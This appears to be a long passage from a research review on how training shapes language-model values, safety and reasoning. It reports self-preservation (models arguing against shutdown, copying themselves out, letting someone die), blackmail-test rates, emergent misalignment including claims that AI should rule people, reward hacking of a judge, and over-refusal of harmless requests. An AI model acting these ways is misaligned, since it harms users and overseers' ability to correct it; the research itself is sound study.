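In the second row, every example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the test, yet the rate fell by only a third. Adding the AI's reasons brought it down to 3%. The advice data is more impressive because it looks so different from the test: a person has the dilemma, and the model only gives advice and has no tools it could use to do harm. This data matched the best result with 1/28 as much text. It also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on imitations of the test led to good test scores but didn't improve behaviour much more widely.

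These results don't cleanly separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of the answers' general quality. To get examples that discussed values, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the model that wrote them to be open, honest and respectful of human decisions, then removed the instructions before training. The instructions probably changed more than the explanations. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training, even though the answers still gave advice.

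de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried a simpler case. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to put the final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answers, the figure rose to 94.5%. This looks like strong support for teaching reasons, although the sentence states a rule more than it justifies one. But an irrelevant sentence about the question belonging to a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain.

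Reasons also make bad behaviour generalise, so whoever writes them has to choose good ones. In another of their experiments, training a model on answers that explained why its continued operation matters made it argue more strongly, in new situations, against being shut down.

### Documents or conversations?

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. They suspected that Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining when its safety training didn't cover a situation. Sonnet 4 had behaved worse when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any resembled the blackmail scenario.

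Tice and colleagues had found that fiction hardly helped. For example, they had rewritten classic novels to include a loyal AI companion. They suggested that too much of the text was plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories described the character's reasons and feelings, and its models were much more capable. Either difference could explain why stories worked for Anthropic but hardly helped in the earlier study. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of their stories mattered.

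*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters to care about animals, using either about 3,000 documents or a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model scored 77% after training on the documents and 40% after training on the questions and answers. But the documents contained 5.12 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 0.19 million, so the experiment doesn't show whether the form or the amount of text made the difference.

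### Does the lesson last?

Good conduct that a developer teaches a model early has to last through later training on many other things. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage of the documents had disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Model-Spec Midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in May 2026, did better. It trains a model first on synthetic documents about a written specification of its values, then on answers that follow the specification. Li's team compared this with training on the answers alone, and released a version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B trained each way. The specification set out a philosophy of impermanence, which should make a model less attached to its own survival.

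De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned both versions further on ordinary instructions and tested whether the models would copy themselves out of a company's systems or let someone die to protect themselves. At the worst point, the version without the documents had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the version with them. They ran the comparison only once, but the gap is large.

They also found that training on answers written by Claude had made Qwen worse at graduate-level science questions. Replay recovered most of the lost ability, as it did in the experiments on forgetting. They mixed Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions into the training from the start, and the model kept its good behaviour. Using another Claude model's answers to the same instructions didn't help, and adding Qwen's answers only after this training restored the ability but weakened the good behaviour.

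The effect of Anthropic's documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, and behaviour kept improving. However, that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only correct reasoning, and the effect of the documents mostly faded outside the original questions. No one has yet tested whether principles taught early would survive long training that rewards the opposite, such as finishing a task by any means.

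Documents can also prepare a model for bad training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model with 120 billion parameters a new word for a setting in which AI systems misbehave for research. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, telling it each time that it was in that setting. Outside the setting, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned the same way without the documents. An ordinary instruction to give harmful advice, used only during fine-tuning, worked better. The documents also did not reliably help models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Because one of these models is smaller and the other larger, O'Brien and colleagues suspect the training settings rather than model size.

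## Does training for one of the three abilities help or harm the others?

Training a model to behave well changes the same parameters as training it in mathematics or programming, so a developer trying to improve one ability can accidentally damage or improve another.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model forget safe behaviour. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, it began to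 set out a plan. When the original model was given the same amount of training on school mathematics instead, it still refused.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that training on just 100 harmless examples could raise the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had removed the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two kinds of request using each original model's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the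 probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

So these models still represented the request as harmful, but that representation had less influence on how the answer began. A probe can only show that information is present, not that the model uses it. But Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored refusals, and that starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the success rate by 50% without any training. The knowledge was still in the model but hidden, much like the facts that Palit and colleagues recovered.

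### Replaying refusals has a price

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two models on programming, German summaries and science questions, one after another, in all six orders. Both models complied with more harmful requests after training than before, whatever the order. Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8% of harmful requests at the start and 20% to 52% at the end, depending on the order. When science questions came first, training on them raised the rate only to 10.4%, but the versions trained on them last ended at an average of 47.7%.

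Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 replay examples into each task. These examples paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. They trained the models either to imitate these responses or to match the original model's output scores for them. The table gives averages over three of the orders. The harmless requests in this test look dangerous, so models can easily refuse them by mistake.

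| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three tasks, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Imitating the replay answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
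| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Imitation nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Matching the original model mostly preserved its behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour was good, and the original Mistral answered half of the harmful requests. Some of the caution Llama lost was excessive, since it had refused 72% of the harmless requests (second row). Scores on the three tasks were similar across methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these differences.

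### Narrow bad examples can cause broad misbehaviour

Training on bad examples can weaken refusals and also cause misaligned answers on unrelated topics. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should rule over people. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

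Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the same kind of flawed code was presented as educational, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. One common explanation is that the model takes on the character of someone who would secretly sabotage a user's work. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes this and reports a simpler pattern, in which misbehaviour is worse on questions that the original model represents as closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between this distance and misbehaviour was −0.73.

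In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject and the task of harmful training examples separately. They wrote 12 sets of harmful answers about medicine, finance and sport, in the form of advice, tutoring, criticism or summaries. They fine-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one set at a time and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too, but less likely to write misleading summaries.

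The misalignment rate also depends on which bad examples the model is trained on. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of the bad data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% gave 20%.

Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through harmless text. Askin and colleagues used a deliberately misaligned model as a teacher for a student that started as a copy of the original, well-behaved model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the teacher's misalignment rate was 83.3% and the original's was 6.7%. These are the students' rates after training:

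| How the student learned | On varied everyday requests | On mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The team had removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text for the everyday requests. In the last method, the student never trained on the teacher's text, and filtering out the student's own bad answers didn't prevent the effect. This matters for reasoning because developers often use one model's solutions or scores to train another. Checking that the mathematics is correct and the text is harmless would not catch this problem.

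Good behaviour spread even more easily. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any of the 12 sets brought its misalignment rate close to zero. The models had already had extensive safety training, which may have made them easy to realign.

### Trick questions and safety

Training models to reason through trick questions seems to make them safer. A model asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away may recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to get there. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, suspected that the same habit makes models miss harmful requests disguised by harmless-looking stories. They trained three models on 72,000 trick questions based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese online forum. Each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities on those answers towards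 those of a frozen copy that had been given a note explaining the trick. The training did not specifically reward refusals.

Across three models and three tests, the share of unsafe or controversial answers fell in eight of nine cases, by an average of 9 percentage points. The team also fine-tuned the models on 5,000 ordinary safety examples, with or without the trick questions first. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

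| Training | Strata-Sword: unsafe or controversial | WildJailbreak: unsafe or controversial | SafeDialBench: unsafe or controversial | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 77% | 65% | 4% |
| Trick questions | 30.5% | 47% | 59% | 2% |
| Safety examples | 23.3% | 65% | 59% | 6% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 14.2% | 41% | 50% | 8% |

The models' written reasoning suggests why the combination worked. After safety training, models that had also trained on trick questions were about 15 percentage points more likely than those that had not to apply a safety rule before planning how to help, though both groups worked out what a disguised request was asking for about equally often. As in the fine-tuning experiments, recognising harm was not enough to make a model refuse.

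Wang and colleagues classed 681 of the trick questions (0.95%) as related to safety and did not retrain the models without them. Even that small share could matter, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals with only a few safety examples. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a model on ordinary questions by the same method, so some of the benefit may come from the method rather than the trick questions. They ran each version only once. After training on the trick questions alone, two of the three models scored 5 and 7 points lower on a programming test.

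Other reasoning training often makes models less careful. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat versions they came from. The reasoning models were better at mathematics but generally produced more toxic text, whether they had been trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The supervised models also refused 83% of a set of plain moral questions, up from 0.5% before the training, so the change was not simply a loss of caution.

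Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that harmful answers became, on average, 25 percentage points more common after supervised training on reasoning and 3 points less common after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Part of that 3-point fall, however, came from a mathematics model that had given harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest test before reinforcement learning. In the same test, reinforcement learning raised the rate for a safer 32-billion-parameter chat model from 9.9% to 15.7%. Supervised training did more damage, with two versions of that chat model reaching 27.5% and 50.3%.

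### Keeping old knowledge while learning to reason

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, examined how reasoning training affects older knowledge. They used the next-token loss for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The training program keeps a model's correct attempts at a problem and weights each by 1/p, where p is the share of attempts that were correct. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each correct one counts four times. The program can then mix old text into the same training steps.

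The team pretrained a model with 124 million parameters and trained it on puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower. They compared eight pairs of reinforcement learning runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in that one also included some pretraining text. The runs with the text had lower loss on held-out pretraining text in all eight pairs. In the best case, the loss was 2.54 instead of 2.62, which makes the correct next token about 8% more probable (as a geometric mean). Their average score on five general benchmarks was higher in seven pairs, but every difference was under 0.7 points. Their puzzle accuracy was lower in most comparisons.

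Retention therefore improved, but reasoning was usually somewhat worse. Both runs in each pair had the same number of reinforcement learning updates, so less training on the puzzles does not explain the difference. A larger model might have more capacity for both. The benchmark scores are a weak measure of retention here, because a model this small probably does little better than guessing on some of the benchmarks.

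In a second experiment, old and new learning supported each other. Song and colleagues trained versions of a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics, mixing in up to 5% of other text, including web pages and code. Accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. They then trained these versions on programming without the extra text. Every version trained on the mixture ended up more accurate on both programming tests than a model trained in separate stages, although each had started out less accurate.

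### Which conflicts are basic?

Cho and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows when rewarding one thing must affect another. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by w and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average chance of a safe answer then changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

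Here g is the chance that a way of answering earns the reward, s is the chance that it is safe, and β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. The averages use the original model's probabilities. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose instead that an agent works carefully in 90% of its attempts and breaks a rule in the other 10%, and that only the rule-breaking attempts finish the task. With β = 0.5, training would raise the share of rule-breaking attempts from 10% to 45%. To remove this conflict between finishing the task and following the rules, the developer would have to change the reward, or change the task so that careful attempts can succeed. Better pretraining data would not remove it.

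Refusals involve another basic conflict, because some harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. Better reasoning can reduce mistakes, but any model that can't always tell the two apart has to risk either refusing harmless requests or answering harmful ones. It may also be hard to stop bad lessons from spreading beyond the cases in training, since developers rely on the same kind of generalisation when they teach good conduct with a few examples.

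How much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals depends heavily on how it is done. In Cao and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning on the Alpaca instruction data weakened refusals in all seven models, while fine-tuning on school mathematics did so in only one.

How much safety training harms reasoning also seems to depend on how the training is done. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training could restore a reasoning model's safety but made it worse at reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between the two. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary safety training lowered the average score on five reasoning tests by only about one or two points.

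### Testing a model that keeps changing

A safety test measures a model's behaviour only at the time of the test. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) notes that developers keep revising deployed models and that each revision can erode what earlier training achieved. An agent's behaviour can also change as it saves notes, even if nobody retrains the model.

A good result for one update is limited evidence about the next, even when the developer repeats the recipe exactly. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times with different random seeds. Across the three runs, rates of harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Short updates also need testing, because in the tracked runs that ended with weakened refusals, 9 of the final 22 points of damage had appeared after an eighth of the training. If each update independently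 had a 5% chance of seriously weakening safety, the probability of at least one such failure in 20 updates would be 64%.

Developers also need to test what the model does, because a test of whether it recognises harmful requests might have passed all 138 of Cao and colleagues' versions. The tests need to include harmless requests, or an update that makes the model refuse too much will look like an improvement. Askin and colleagues' results suggest testing the kind of task used in the update, on many subjects. Tests of an agent should include its accumulated memory.

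Running all these tests after every saved note would be impractical, so developers have to decide which changes are large enough to require them. This is difficult because task order matters, and an update that does little harm to one version of a model can do much more harm to a later one.

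## Is targeted training an alternative to scale or another use of it?

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data both take a great deal of compute, so a defender of scale can argue that they are new uses of compute rather than alternatives to scale. How strong that argument is depends on which case for scale they are making.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) makes the most influential case in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on 70 years of AI research. He argues that general methods that can use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if compute were fixed, which makes building in what people know about the task the easiest way to improve a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile, compute gets much cheaper, and a method based on search or learning overtakes the hand-built one.

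In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves. This dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

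In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton says he wants programs that can make discoveries, not ones that "contain what we have discovered". He doesn't recommend training on web text, and by his standard a model that predicts what people have written is a doubtful example of the lesson. A model that learns from its own attempts at a problem is a better one.

Sutton's examples are less general than his conclusion. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play millions of games and get a correct reward for each. The vision networks he praises also keep some built-in knowledge, since convolution relies on the assumption that the same small pattern can appear anywhere in an image. His lesson is also about the long run, so it is of little use to a developer who has to release a model next year.

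The scaling hypothesis predicts that neural networks with a simple design and a simple objective will gain increasingly general abilities as parameters, data and compute grow. *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* (Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer, 2025) rejects an optimistic version in which such growth could improve models indefinitely. If the hypothesis means that pretraining on web text is all a developer needs, the heavy use of reinforcement learning is evidence against it as a practical plan. Developers would be unlikely to pay for that training if a slightly larger pretraining run did the same job. But reinforcement learning supports a broader version of the hypothesis that covers any simple method that improves with compute.

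### Learning from experience

In 2025 Sutton and David Silver, another reinforcement learning researcher, published a paper that The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* presents as building on the bitter lesson. They argue that human data will become a bottleneck and that agents need a source of data that improves as they do, such as their own experience, because a stronger agent can attempt harder things. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". Their proposed agents would learn over a lifetime instead of in short conversations, and their rewards would come from what happens in the world, not from a person judging an action in advance.

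Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers is partly another use of scale. The developer supplies the problems and the checker, and the model uses compute to find the solutions. Training on answers written by experts, or on a detailed list of what a good essay contains, relies much more on human knowledge.

Synthetic data is harder to classify. Generating it uses compute, but Sutton and Khurram Javed call it "a big mistake" on Sequoia Capital's podcast page. One way to classify it is by where the new information comes from. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result can give the model information that no one had. If the model only rewrites a web page, the facts still come from the original, although the new version may be easier to learn from.

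*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes five levels of training, with people doing less of the work at each. At the first level, people judge each answer. At the second, developers turn human judgements into a reusable evaluator. At the third, rewards come from other sources, such as the outcome of a game, and at the fourth, the system also creates its own tasks and environments. At the fifth, which the paper treats as an ideal, the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. People still set the goals and safety limits at every level. The risks grow at higher levels, because a model can exploit a flawed reward, and a system that invents its own tasks may drift towards ones that teach it nothing useful.

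### What extra compute needs to work on

More compute helps only if the objective keeps rewarding real improvement. Next-token prediction does this unusually well because the only way to lower the loss on new text is to predict it better, and every token provides a correction. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

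A learned reward can also stop measuring what the developer wants. The AI company Reflection used a language model as a judge to compare its model's answers with reference answers and reward the better ones. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, scores on a separate test rose early in the first version of this training, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. A second version levelled off early. The scores kept rising only after the developers switched to stronger judges and reference answers and fixed the loopholes. They also collected new human ratings every two weeks, because only ratings of the latest answers could reliably show whether the judge still agreed with people.

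Training data has to contain something worth learning at every stage. A weak model that gets better at predicting web text also gets better at arithmetic, because it has almost everything left to learn and the web includes some arithmetic. Much of a strong model's remaining loss comes from text such as forum slang, rambling asides and the names of strangers, and predicting these better does little to improve its mathematics.

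The rare-pattern argument also applies here, but it does not depend on mathematics being hard to learn. A proof is often easier for a good model to predict than a personal blog, because each step follows from the last. Developers who raise the share of mathematics in the training data are choosing what the model learns with their compute, so data curation works together with scale.

### How reinforcement learning improves with compute

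Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out how performance grows during reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted this curve:

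$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R_C is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the starting share. A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

Suppose two recipes both start at 30% with B = 2. One has a ceiling of 52% and reaches the halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours. The other has a ceiling of 61% and needs 3,000.

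| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.0% | 33.1% |
| 3,000 | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| 10,000 | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| 100,000 | 52.0% | 61.0% |

A developer who stopped at 3,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice, and they sorted common choices by whether they mainly affected the ceiling or the speed:

| Change to the training | Main effect |
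|---|---|
| A larger model | Higher ceiling |
| Longer written reasoning (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More problems in each training step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| A different loss function | Higher ceiling |
| More exact arithmetic in the model's last layer | Ceiling up from 52% to 61% |
| Writing new attempts while the model is still training on old ones | Faster, nearly the same ceiling |
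| How the program averages losses and rescales rewards | Mostly speed |

An apparent ceiling may come from a fault in the software rather than a limit of the method. One set of chips generated the attempts and another updated the model, and because of small rounding differences, the two sets computed different probabilities for the same tokens. Exact arithmetic fixed this and raised the ceiling by nine points without changing the data or the size of the model.

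The choice of problems is harder to classify. Khatri and colleagues say that the order and selection of problems mainly affect training speed, but in one of their tests, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling. The distinction between speed and ceiling also became less clear once they had combined the best choices into a single recipe, because undoing one choice at a time then usually made training slower and left the ceiling about the same.

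Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run with this recipe, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, although that comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model. This result is consistent with the chess study, in which better pretrained models gained more from later training.

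Each curve describes one model and one set of problems, and additional compute meant repeating the same problems. The curves therefore don't predict the effect of new problems or better pretraining data. Their forecasts were also less reliable outside the subject of the training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes curves fitted to the first 200 steps of two runs, which then continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute. Results in mathematics mostly followed the forecasts, while those in programming and planning were more erratic.

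The same study compared Khatri and colleagues' curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while a run on mathematics and programming levelled off. Not having seen a plateau yet is therefore little evidence that none is coming. Even without a plateau, further gains require far more compute. If each tenfold increase adds five points, going from 70% to 85% takes a thousand times as much.

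### What two developers do

Two technical reports from 2026 show how developers combine scale with targeted training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model built from scratch, and Reflection's report describes Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

| Stage | MAI-Thinking-1 | Beam |
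|---|---|---|
| Parameters, and the part used for each token | 1 trillion, 35 billion | 501 billion, 23 billion |
| Pretraining | 30 trillion tokens, with no text generated on purpose by language models | 23.8 trillion tokens, after filtering out explicit content and personal data |
| Mid-training | 3.55 trillion tokens, with emphasis on science, mathematics and code | Two stages, which extend the context window to a million tokens |
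| Separate specialists | Science and mathematics; programming and tools; helpfulness and safety | Reasoning and agent work; helpfulness, safety and conversation |
| Last step | Combine the three into one model | Train one model to match both specialists |

Microsoft AI calls its process a "hill-climbing machine". Data pipelines, training environments, rewards, benchmarks and safety tests form one loop, in which the team makes a change, measures the result and keeps what works. It tests pretraining changes at several model sizes because the apparent benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. Researchers found the same problem with strict filtering.

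Both companies measure such changes in units of compute. Reflection first fits a curve to its existing recipe, L = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and L the loss. If a change reaches the loss L with compute C, its efficiency is

$$CE = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The efficiency is the compute the old recipe would have needed for the same loss, divided by the compute the new one used. Suppose b is −0.05 and better data lowers the part of the loss above c by 1%. The efficiency is then 0.99⁻²⁰, or 1.22, so the better data lowers the loss as much as 22% more compute would. By this measure, data curation and scale are interchangeable as ways to lower the loss.

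Beam also shows how much compute targeted training can use. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, and the main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 similar chips for four weeks. If all of them ran throughout, reinforcement learning took more chip time than pretraining. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At full capacity, about four-fifths of Beam's reinforcement learning chips generated attempts and the rest updated the model. This is the large-scale search and learning that Sutton describes, applied to tasks that Reflection chose.

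### Separate teachers for ability and safety

Beam's safety training began with little help from its pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that filters for particular kinds of harm are still to come. Most of the work went into the specialist for safety and conversation:

1. A language model read Reflection's safety policy and wrote several answers to each request, with its reasoning.
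2. A judge discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
3. Another model rewrote the reasoning as general thinking about safety, and the developers removed the policy from the input before training.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the specialist for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

Reflection combined the specialists by training a single student model on the student's own attempts. At each token, training moved the student's probabilities towards those of one teacher. The reasoning specialist was the teacher for mathematics and programming, and the other specialist was the teacher for safety and conversation. They shared tasks such as following complex instructions. Fine-tuning on examples from both teachers had not been enough for the student to match them.

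The student kept most of what its teachers could do. It scored 67.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, compared with the reasoning specialist's 62.2%, but on another programming test it scored 40.2% compared with 43.4%. The trade-off was larger for safety. Reinforcement learning had made the safety specialist 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% less likely to answer harmless ones. Merging reversed about half of that improvement and nearly all of that loss. The final model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

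One comparison in the report is close to a controlled test of scale. Reflection increased an early version of the safety specialist from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training data and recipe the same. Wrongful refusals fell by 48.7%, but success at handling harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%. The larger model seems to have learned a more precise rule from the same examples, as defenders of scale would expect, but it didn't become safer in every respect. The comparison covers only one pair of models on a preliminary test.

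A developer's training recipe shows what the developer believes works, but most of it has never been tested in controlled experiments. The two companies' recipes also differ. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 began reinforcement learning without having seen any worked reasoning from other models, while Reflection fine-tuned its models on example reasoning first. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5% on the 2026 AIME and Reflection's Beam scored 96.9%, so neither choice seems essential for good results in competition mathematics.

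### Is the problem in the architecture?

Rodchenko and colleagues, who work at Google but wrote in a personal capacity, take a third view, that the main obstacle is neither data nor scale. They say that failures of robust reasoning are "primarily rooted" in model architecture and learning algorithms. They argue that more data helps most when the patterns in a task are stable, as in translation, because languages change slowly. It helps less with spotting misinformation, because people keep inventing new kinds. A strong form of this view would be that neither more nor better data can remove the failures.

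Their evidence was thin. They relied on conversations with unnamed experts and on the errors that OpenAI's o1 still made in January 2025 on slightly altered benchmark questions and on FrontierMath's difficult problems. They also acknowledged that step-by-step training text had improved reasoning considerably, so they did not hold the strong form of the view.

Progress since then counts heavily against the strong form. GPT-6 Astra has almost completely solved the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and changing the numbers in a word problem no longer hurts the best models' performance much. OpenAI has not published that model's architecture, but MAI-Thinking-1 and Beam are Transformers, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their developers have modified it, mostly to make it more efficient and stable. When Microsoft AI compared its layout with two that put expert layers throughout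 the network, the alternatives were 0.94 and 1.03 times as efficient per arithmetic operation. These are small variations, so they don't show what a very different architecture could do.

The part of the claim about learning algorithms has held up better. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which trains models differently from next-token prediction. But o1 had already been trained this way when Rodchenko and colleagues were writing, so what followed was largely more and better training of the same kind. Reinforcement learning also needs suitable problems and reliable checkers, which are a form of chosen data.

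Architecture limits what a model can do in a single step, but training can overcome this limit by teaching the model to write down its steps, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' chain-following task. Architecture is more plausibly the obstacle in continual learning, because fixed parameters can't store new knowledge and small models can run out of room for it. Even there, training accounted for most of the gains from Google's sleep method. The best models' remaining mistakes with images could also have an architectural cause, because writing out more reasoning hardly helps them count objects. Training different architectures on the same images and comparing their errors would settle this, but nobody has done it yet.
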